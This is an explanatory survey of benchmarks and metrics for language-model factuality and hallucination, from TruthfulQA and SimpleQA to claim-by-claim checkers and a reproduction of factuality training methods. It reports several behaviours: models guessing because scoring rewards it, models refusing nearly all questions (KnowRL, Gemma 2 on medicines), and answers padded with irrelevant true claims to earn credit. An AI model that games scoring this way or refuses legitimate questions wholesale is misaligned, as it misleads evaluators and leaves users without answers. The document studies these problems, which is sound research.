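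Lin and colleagues first wrote questions for their benchmark and removed those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they learned to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. The benchmark therefore targets GPT-3's weaknesses. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and they score informativeness separately. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures.

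Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size, presumably because it had learned people's misconceptions better. But *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with size.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which originally compared the likelihoods a model assigned to prepared answers. Later testers often showed a model all the options and asked it to choose, which allows a shortcut. Several wrong options were paraphrases of one another, and a model can rule these out because only one option is right. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, calculated that simple rules like this could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the question.

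In response, Evans and colleagues released a version that gives each question one true and one false answer, similar in format and length where possible. Nearly all models did better on this version, and the researchers take this as a sign that the extra options had not been helping. This is weak evidence, because random guessing between two options is right half the time.

The new version also has surface cues to which answer is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features, including word count, hedging and whether an answer opens with a negation. It picked the true answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. True answers to questions about misconceptions are often denials, and 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2% and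 largely preserved the ranking of 14 models. Because the classifier learned from labelled answers, its accuracy doesn't show whether language models use these cues.

A tester can avoid this cue when writing the pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) makes false sentences by changing one content word, as in "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and never by adding "not".

Style can also lower a model's score unfairly. Bang and colleagues scored Llama 3.1 405B on TruthfulQA by likelihood and then read its full answers. On more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the benchmark, likelihood scoring marked the model wrong although its answer could have been correct. They suggest that a model may give a false option a higher probability because the option's tone is closer to the model's own. They also found errors in the answer key, such as the claim that recreational cannabis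 is illegal in every Asian country, which was untrue for a time after Thailand decriminalised it.

### Questions about things that don't exist

A tester who asks about something invented does not need an answer key, because any confident description of it is false, however well it reads. The test needs only written answers, so it also works on closed models.

Bang and colleagues built such a test into HalluLens. They made 8,000 names by recombining words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked them against databases of real names. One prompt is about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. They made another 1,950 names of businesses, events and products by having two language models propose names and a third combine them, then searched the web to check that the results did not exist. Generating new names for each evaluation makes it hard for a model to memorise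 the test.

A grader, Llama 3.1 70B, then decided whether each answer treated the invented thing as real. It agreed with human judgements on 94.8% of a sample of 440 answers. The table gives the share of names that six of the thirteen tested models accepted as real:

| Model | Recombined species and medicines | Businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.1% | 11.2% |
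| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |

Every model accepted more of the recombined names, possibly because they look just like the names of real but obscure species. Acceptance also varied greatly by subject, with GPT-4o accepting 21.8% of the invented medicines but 91.4% of the invented bacteria.

A low rate doesn't always mean that a model can tell real things from invented ones. Google's Gemma 2 models scored 0% on medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine. Llama 3.1 405B, the best model overall, also declined to answer 56.8% of short questions about real subjects. But general caution can't explain all of its success, because Claude 3 Sonnet declined about as many of those questions and still accepted most of the recombined names.

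These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on questions they were unlikely to have the knowledge to answer. The error rate was 5.6% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Only about a fifth of the questions concerned fictional things, and the rest covered private, recent or specialist information. GPT-4o, which accepted many invented names in HalluLens, had an error rate of 8.9%, lower than that of the newer Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's very different results on the two tests suggest that the choice of questions can affect results more than the choice of model.

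## Short questions, wrong answers and refusals

Questions about invented things show whether a model makes things up, but not how many real facts it can recall. To measure that, testers ask short factual questions, compare each answer with a key, and count refusals separately from mistakes. The model has no search tool, so it must rely on what it learned in training. Most answers are a single name, number or date, so there is little prose to sway a grader.

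### Writing a question with one answer

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, quickly became the standard test of this kind. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe the rules that human annotators followed when writing its 4,326 questions:

- The question has one indisputable answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The annotator had to ask "which city" or "which company".
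- The answer does not change over time. A question about a television character's partner has to name the season.
- A web page supports the answer, and a second annotator who has not seen it arrives at the same one.
- At least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, is wrong.

The last rule makes the test hard by design, so a model that scores 40% does not get 60% of ordinary questions wrong.

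The question "In what year did Marta Helvig design her first bridge?" would satisfy the first two rules, but its answer key could still be wrong. If both annotators relied on websites that had copied the newspaper's misprint, the key would be 1985, and a model that correctly answered 1958 would be marked wrong.

To estimate how often the questions or the answer key were at fault, Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Of those, 15 were grading mistakes and 13 were the annotator's mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question also asked for the month. The other 28 came from faults in the questions or the key, so the error rate is about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Errors at this rate matter little for a model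 that scores 40%, but they would make differences between models that score near 97% meaningless.

A language model compares each answer with the reference answer and gives one of three grades. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even with a hedge, so "probably 1962, but I'm not sure" is incorrect if the reference answer is 1963. Anything else, such as "I don't know", counts as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

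The third grade, for unanswered questions, shows a difference between models that a score counting only correct answers would hide. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and left 1.0% unanswered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer correctly (28.9%) but also far fewer incorrectly (36.1%), because it declined to answer the other 35.0%.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

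A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found that many of the original questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. About a third of all answers were dates, so the test would have understated the overall accuracy of a model that was unusually bad at dates. Some of the test's own answers were wrong or disputed.

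The researchers tracked how each change affected one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using SimpleQA's overall measure, the F-score. This is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly and the percentage of its attempted answers that are correct.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
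| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The final score is almost the same as the original because two changes mostly offset each other. Correcting the answer key and the grading of numbers raised the score by 4.4 points, so some of the model's apparent mistakes had been faults in the test. Removing easy questions then reversed most of that gain.

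The old instructions required numerical answers to be correct to the last significant figure. A model that gave 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 was marked wrong because the key gave 8,282. To avoid this, the new key accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts, such as the number of games a player appeared in, still need an exact match.

Haas and colleagues also changed how the grader treats an answer that lists several possibilities. Under the original instructions, the grader marked "either 1958 or 1962" as incorrect. It now marks such an answer as not attempted unless the model settles on one year. Under both versions, a model can't earn a point by listing several guesses that include the right one.

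When they had a choice, Haas and colleagues kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, which biased the test against those models. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and at least part of that drop must come from using its own mistakes to choose the questions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also lost about four points each, perhaps because they share gaps in knowledge with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score did not fall, although Gemini 2.0 Flash was also used to choose the questions.

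Models with search tools scored almost perfectly on SimpleQAVerified, so the test measures a model's memory and reveals little about a chatbot that looks things up.

It also favours obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues instead built the memory test in the FACTS Leaderboard from questions that many users had shown an interest in. They kept the ones that models found hard and required every answer to have support in Wikipedia. A model has very likely seen Wikipedia in training, so a wrong answer on this test is more likely to mean that the model failed to recall the fact than that it never saw it.

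### Why counting right answers rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing whenever its guess has any chance of being right. Suppose its best guess for the year of Helvig's first bridge is 1958, which it gives a 5% chance of being right. Answering "1958" scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

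Kalai and colleagues use their bound on errors to explain why a pretrained model makes mistakes, and they argue that this scoring is why models still hallucinate after tuning. Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a method that makes a model more willing to say "I don't know" looks worse. The argument first appeared in OpenAI's preprint of September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

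Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real users' requests out of ten. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, but only 3 or 4 for one that does not help the user. A grader might well judge "I don't know" unhelpful and score it below a reply with errors.

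A model can be more accurate than another and still give far more wrong answers, because the other declines to answer more often. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left most questions unanswered.

When the instructions said that only right answers counted and that the model should always guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini, with an accuracy of 21.8% compared with 20.2%. GPT-5-mini attempted an additional 62% or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so its earlier abstentions were mostly justified.

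The F-score reduces the reward for guessing but does not remove it. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions not attempted, it is

$$F = \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}.$$

If the model answers one more question instead of leaving it blank, the denominator grows by 1 whether or not the answer is right, and the numerator grows by 2 if it is. With a probability $p$ of being right, the guess raises the expected score when

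$$\frac{2c + 2p}{2c + 2i + n + 1} > \frac{2c}{2c + 2i + n}, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{F}{2}.$$

Wei and colleagues warn that a guess with more than a 50% chance of being right always raises a model's F-score on average. For most models the threshold is much lower. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

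Haas and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were each right about 54% of the time when they answered. GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 only 35.5%. As a result, GPT-5 had a much higher F-score, 52.3 compared with 28.3, even though it gave wrong answers to about 44% of all questions, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.

### The price of a wrong answer

A tester can remove the incentive by deducting points for mistakes. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $L$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can expect

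$$p - (1 - p)L$$

from answering. This is positive when $p > L/(1 + L)$. If the tester wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above some threshold $t$, then $t$ must equal $L/(1+L)$, and solving for $L$ gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1 - t}.$$

| Answer only above this confidence | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
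| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold of 75%, a 60% guess has an expected score of $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so the model should abstain. (OpenAI's preprint misprints this penalty as 2, but its formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) The tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a mistake. The guess then earns 0.6 points on average, less than the 0.75 for abstaining.

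Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, a format they call an open rubric. Otherwise a model has to guess how cautious to be, and a bold model can win under one penalty while a careful one wins under another. When the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it answers.

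The test used SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With no rubric in the question, this check reduced the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for each mistake, the check improved every model's score. GPT-5's average rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

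The check also helped slightly when the rubric stated no penalty. The instructions there told the models never to abstain, so each one used the check to pick the better of its two answers instead.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by replying "I don't know" to every question. The instructions stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which made the models abstain more, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

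The experiment shows which choice scores better. It does not test whether developers would follow the scores, although that seems likely given how much attention leaderboards get. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could learn to be careful on tests that state one and still present guesses as facts in conversation.

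### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, is now one of the nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index, a prominent overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, produces both.

The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Models have no search tool and are instructed to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This is looser than a stated threshold, since each model has to apply its own standard of confidence.

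The grader can also mark an answer as partially correct. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

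$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It corresponds to a penalty of 1, so guessing pays above 50% confidence.

When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by never answering.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the current version dropped questions that had become too easy. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 57% (rounding in the published figures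 allows anything from 51% to 63%).

A few of those answers may come from a different model. The leading entry uses Anthropic's fallback system, which can pass a message to another Claude model when the message triggers a safety filter. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index, mostly on scientific questions.

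Other models had the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon were both at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. A model can have a low hallucination rate just because it rarely answers. LFM3-1.7B could probably answer few of the questions correctly, since Artificial Analysis has found that larger open models generally have higher accuracy.

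Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 57% of those, and abstained or gave a partly correct answer to the rest. Across all questions, it gave a wrong answer to about one in eight.

The denominator shrinks as a model answers more questions correctly, so the rate can rise while mistakes become rarer. If a new version got 85% right and 10% wrong, it would be better on both counts, but its hallucination rate would be 10 out of 15, or 67%.

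A model can also have a low hallucination rate and low accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate of 26% was the lowest at the launch in 2025, but its accuracy was 16%. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong, more than it got right.

### Choosing between models

Which model is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Compare Claude Fable 5.2's results with those of an invented, more cautious model that gets 50% right and 2% wrong, and leaves the rest unanswered:

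| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 (the net score) | 67 | 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 43 | 44 | 0 |
| 9 | −29 | 32 | 0 |

For someone who can easily check an answer, the model that gives more right answers is clearly better. If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, the two models are about equal, and at higher penalties the cautious model is better. This comparison is a little unfair to Claude Fable 5.2, which was not told about the higher penalties and might have abstained more if it had been.

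Even at a fixed penalty for wrong answers, the net score can hide a change between models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the older set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 had both higher accuracy than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) and a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). For every hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net scores were equal.

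Publishing the four counts would solve most of this, because readers could then calculate the accuracy, the hallucination rate and the score at any penalty. But the counts would not show why a model abstained. It may lack the fact, have it with low confidence, or refuse the whole subject, as Gemma 2 did with medicines in HalluLens. A tester can separate these cases by asking each question twice, once allowing "I don't know" and once requiring a guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

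This matters when comparing successive models. If a later model has become more cautious without losing any facts, its accuracy will fall when it is free to abstain but should stay about the same when it must guess.

### What short answers leave out

Most people ask language models for explanations, summaries and biographies, which may contain dozens of claims, rather than for short quiz answers. Wei and colleagues say they do not know whether a model that does well on short questions also writes accurate long answers.

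One reason for doubt is that the model chooses what to include in a long answer. A biography of Marta Helvig could omit her first bridge and most of what else a reader needed, yet still be entirely accurate. A short question asking for the bridge's date forces the model either to give one or to visibly decline.

Short-answer graders also ignore most of what surrounds the answer. Haas and colleagues instruct theirs to grade only the part that directly answers the question, provided nothing else contradicts the answer key. If a model answered that Helvig designed her first bridge in 1958 and added that she was Swedish, it would get full marks. This is sensible for testing one fact at a time, but a model could score well while adding false details to every answer.

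Finally, people often need a model to use a fact that they have not asked about. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that takes it to mean "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, so a search tool will not correct the mistake. A direct question about the abbreviation would test whether the model can recall its meaning, but not whether it uses that meaning when the user is asking for help with something else.

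## Long answers checked claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer reveals little. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences from an early version of ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Testers therefore split a long answer into claims and check each one.

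### From a paragraph to a list of verdicts

Suppose that a model writes this about Marta Helvig, the invented engineer whose first bridge dates from 1958:

> Marta Helvig was a Norwegian engineer. She designed her first bridge, in Kristiansund, in 1962. It is a poem in steel. In later life she taught evening classes.

A program, which usually calls a language model at most steps, then does the following:

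1. Split the paragraph into short claims.
2. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and figures of speech.
3. Replace pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
4. Search for evidence on each claim.
5. Compare the claim with the evidence and label it.

| Text in the answer | Claim to check | What the search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Helvig was a Norwegian engineer | Marta Helvig was a Norwegian engineer | An obituary with the same description | Supported |
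| She designed her first bridge in 1962 | Marta Helvig designed her first bridge in 1962 | Her own records, which give 1958 | Unsupported |
| Her first bridge was in Kristiansund | Marta Helvig's first bridge was in Kristiansund | The town's list of its bridges | Supported |
| It is a poem in steel | None | – | Dropped |
| In later life she taught evening classes | Marta Helvig taught evening classes in later life | Nothing on the subject | Undecidable |

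Step 3 matters because "She designed her first bridge in 1962" could be true of some other engineer.

Claim precision is the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports, which here is two out of four, or 50%. If the tester left out the undecidable claim, precision would be two out of three, or 67%. Most published scores count undecidable claims in the total, so a model loses credit for a true claim that nobody has written about online.

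### How the method developed

Min and colleagues tested biographies, because these contain specific facts, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. Human annotators did the first round for about $4 per biography. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity, which could search the web. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training text to 16% for the rarest. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate, probably because writers tend to mention the best-known facts first and because early mistakes lead to later ones. Short questions would not reveal errors caused by earlier mistakes in the same answer.

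Some of these verdicts were based on what Wikipedia didn't mention. When the researchers examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, seven were errors that they could confirm only by reading a whole page, often because it didn't mention something it would be expected to include if true, such as a film role. Another three were annotators' mistakes.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that testers could check other kinds of text. It also added steps to rewrite vague claims and remove irrelevant ones. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found in *VERISCORE* that SAFE still extracted nearly everything, including "3.2 is a number". It turned one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first being "Longwood House is a place". If each fragment counts separately, one easy fact can add several points to the score.

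VeriScore extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model is given the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace pronouns with what they refer to during extraction. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements.

VeriScore then uses each claim as a search query and compares it with up to ten results. When people did this comparison for 320 claims, they found that the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for about 42%. Song and colleagues therefore merged the last two groups into "unsupported", so a claim with that label is usually unconfirmed rather than contradicted.

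Many unsettled claims were too complex to check against a few lines of search results. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The researchers searched extensively but found no evidence for or against it.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, kept "undecidable" as a separate label. Their method, VERIFY, sorts the parts of an answer by type and checks only the factual ones, ignoring instructions, questions and disclaimers. It refines each search query over five rounds. They used it to choose 1,000 prompts from real conversations in which models had made many errors, with this score for each answer:

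$$H = \frac{U + 0.5\,D}{\sqrt{V}},$$

where $U$ is the number of unsupported claims, $D$ the number of undecidable ones and $V$ the number of checkable ones. The Helvig paragraph scores $(1 + 0.5)/\sqrt{4} = 0.75$. The square root stops a long list of true claims from hiding a few errors.

Llama 3.1 405B had slightly lower precision than the smaller 70B version on the hardest prompts (68.6% against 70.1%), even though it made fewer unsupported claims. Keeping "undecidable" as a third label showed that the larger model lost credit because it used more words such as "solid" and "well-known", and claims containing them tended to be undecidable.

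The method also greatly affects the score. GPT-4o's answers to the hardest prompts had a precision of 57% under FActScore, 67% under SAFE, 76% under VERIFY and 87% under a fourth method, Factcheck-GPT. The methods split answers into claims differently, and Factcheck-GPT relies on the checking model's own memory when it finds no evidence. Precision figures from different methods are therefore not comparable, even if they all cover biographies or the same model.

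### Adding recall to the score

A model can achieve high precision by writing only one safe sentence. To discourage this, SAFE and VeriScore combine precision with a simple measure of recall. If $T$ is the number of claims in an answer, $S$ the number that the evidence supports, and $K$ the number of supported claims expected from a full answer, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

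The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20, precision is 0.80. If $K$ is 20, recall and the combined score are also 0.80. If $K$ is 32, recall for the same answer falls to 0.50 and the combined score to about 0.62.

The choice of $K$ can also decide which of two answers wins:

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Score with K = 20 | Score with K = 32 |
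|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Long | 32 | 50 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The long answer contains 18 unsupported claims and the short one only 4. The short answer scores slightly higher when $K$ is 20, but the long answer scores much higher when $K$ is 32.

Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. $K$ was 11 for a set of everyday chatbot requests, 26 for biographies and 32 for LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed explanations. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) instead describes $K$ as the median number of supported claims, which would usually be lower. Under either rule, an answer's score depends on what other models wrote.

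The formula favours long answers, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 on their tests, and a newer version averaged 43.5. They attribute the difference to length, since the earlier version wrote about sixteen sentences per answer and the newer one about nine.

### Recall against a list of facts

Dividing by $K$ measures how many supported claims an answer contains, but not whether they are the ones the reader needed. A biography could reach $K$ by listing Helvig's addresses without mentioning a bridge. An omission can be as harmful as an error, as when a medical report leaves out a tumour.

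To measure claim recall properly, a tester needs a list of the facts a good answer should contain. *VeriFact* (2025) provides these lists for its benchmark, FactRBench, along with saved copies of the web pages used as evidence, so later testers can repeat the evaluation.

Cheng and colleagues had people write the lists for another part of the FACTS suite, made up of questions about images. An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. For a question about what a pictured locomotive is and when it was introduced, the list has two essential facts, the train's identity and the year 1949. A model identified the train but gave earlier dates, so it covered one fact and contradicted the other.

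GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers, compared with 57.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its coverage score was lower (59.9% against 68.4%). Their overall accuracy was almost equal (44.1% and 46.1%), so that measure alone doesn't show these differences.

Writing lists by hand is slow, and the facts on them are not equally important. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, propose a way to automate the list and weight it. Their program retrieves documents on the question, extracts facts from them and removes duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question, $r$, and for salience, $s$, meaning how central it is to the topic. The fact's importance is

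$$w = \alpha\,\frac{r - 1}{4} + \beta\,\frac{s - 1}{4},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1 and some invented ratings, a list for Marta Helvig might look like this:

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
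|---|---|---|---|
| She was an engineer | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| She designed her first bridge in 1958 | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Her first bridge was in Kristiansund | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| She kept bees | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

An answer that omits one of the four facts has an ordinary recall of 75%, whichever fact it omits. Its weighted recall is 95% if it omits the bees and 67% if it omits the date.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts and concluded that models are much better at precision than at recall. That holds for biographies and for a mixed set of instructions, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had 38.6% precision and 42.6% recall. The evidence is stronger that models cover the few most important facts more reliably than the full list, although a language model rated the facts' importance.

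### Five training methods under the same test

Developers also use these scores to train models, by rewarding answers with more supported claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five such methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). They first repeated each method in a setup close to the original and contacted all five teams about discrepancies. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results.

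| Method | What training rewards | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Answers with high claim precision | Biography precision 5.6 points above standard training | 2.6 points above |
| FactAlign | Answers and single sentences that pass a fact check | Combined score up 24.8 points | Down 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, and refusals over mistakes | SimpleQA score up from 1.9% to 4.6% | Up from 2.0% to 5.7% |
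| FactGRPO | Answers with many supported claims | Biography precision up from 25.9% to 47.1% | Up from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Answers suited to an estimate of what the model knows | Precision up 1.2 points | Up 0.3 points |

Some failures may be due to the reproduction. The FactGRPO run had about a tenth of the original training, and the FactAlign run lacked some of the original data. When the researchers tested the original team's released FactAlign model, it beat its starting point by 2.7 points. FLAME's other claim, that it improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness, failed more clearly. A grader preferred its answers to those from standard training only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

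KnowRL's gain reproduced, but it was misleading. Its SimpleQA score leaves out refusals, and the released model refused 93% of the questions. It answered two of the 500 questions correctly, while the model it started from answered nine.

The reward favors refusing whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds, because a correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. In four of the researchers' own training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. This did not happen in a run that used the paper's settings and included the method's preliminary fine-tuning stage.

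Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the results on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies and the 253 factual instructions in Alpaca-Fact. They scored the long answers with VeriScore.

| Training | SimpleQA, correct | TruthfulQA, correct | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Alpaca-Fact precision |
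|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.4% | 41.6% | 12.0 | 35.1% | 61.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 42.4% | 10.6 | 33.8% | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 43.5% | 11.7 | 34.3% | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 40.3% | 11.3 | 28.1% | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 23.1% | 10.1 | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 17.0% | 0.4 | 37.4% | 10.1% |

No method generally improved on the base model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because its answers were a few words long. Short answers also explain its low precision on Alpaca-Fact, where most of them contained no checkable claim and counted as zero. Leaving those out would raise its precision from 10.1% to 78.1%.

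FactGRPO was more accurate than the base model on SimpleQA, but it also guessed far more. It attempted 586 of the 1,000 questions, compared with the base model's 188, and got only 18 more right. It also made one small but statistically significant gain on biographies. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, its combined score was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the base model.

The study is good evidence that published gains of this kind do not transfer easily to a new model and test. It is weaker evidence that the methods can't work, because it used one small model, updated only a small set of added parameters, trained each version once, and often trained for less time than the original teams. It also left out the method of Chen, Asai and colleagues, which rewarded answers that no retrieved web passage contradicted.

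### How much the metric itself moves

Amatya and colleagues found that several choices in the scoring changed the results more than any of the training methods did.

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one irrelevant to the request. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. Its claim that they consider the climate is true, so it received credit. For every method except FAITH, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained such filler.

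For the methods that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are upper limits, because the filter also removed relevant claims. When two human annotators agreed on whether a claim was relevant, their judgment matched the filter's for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

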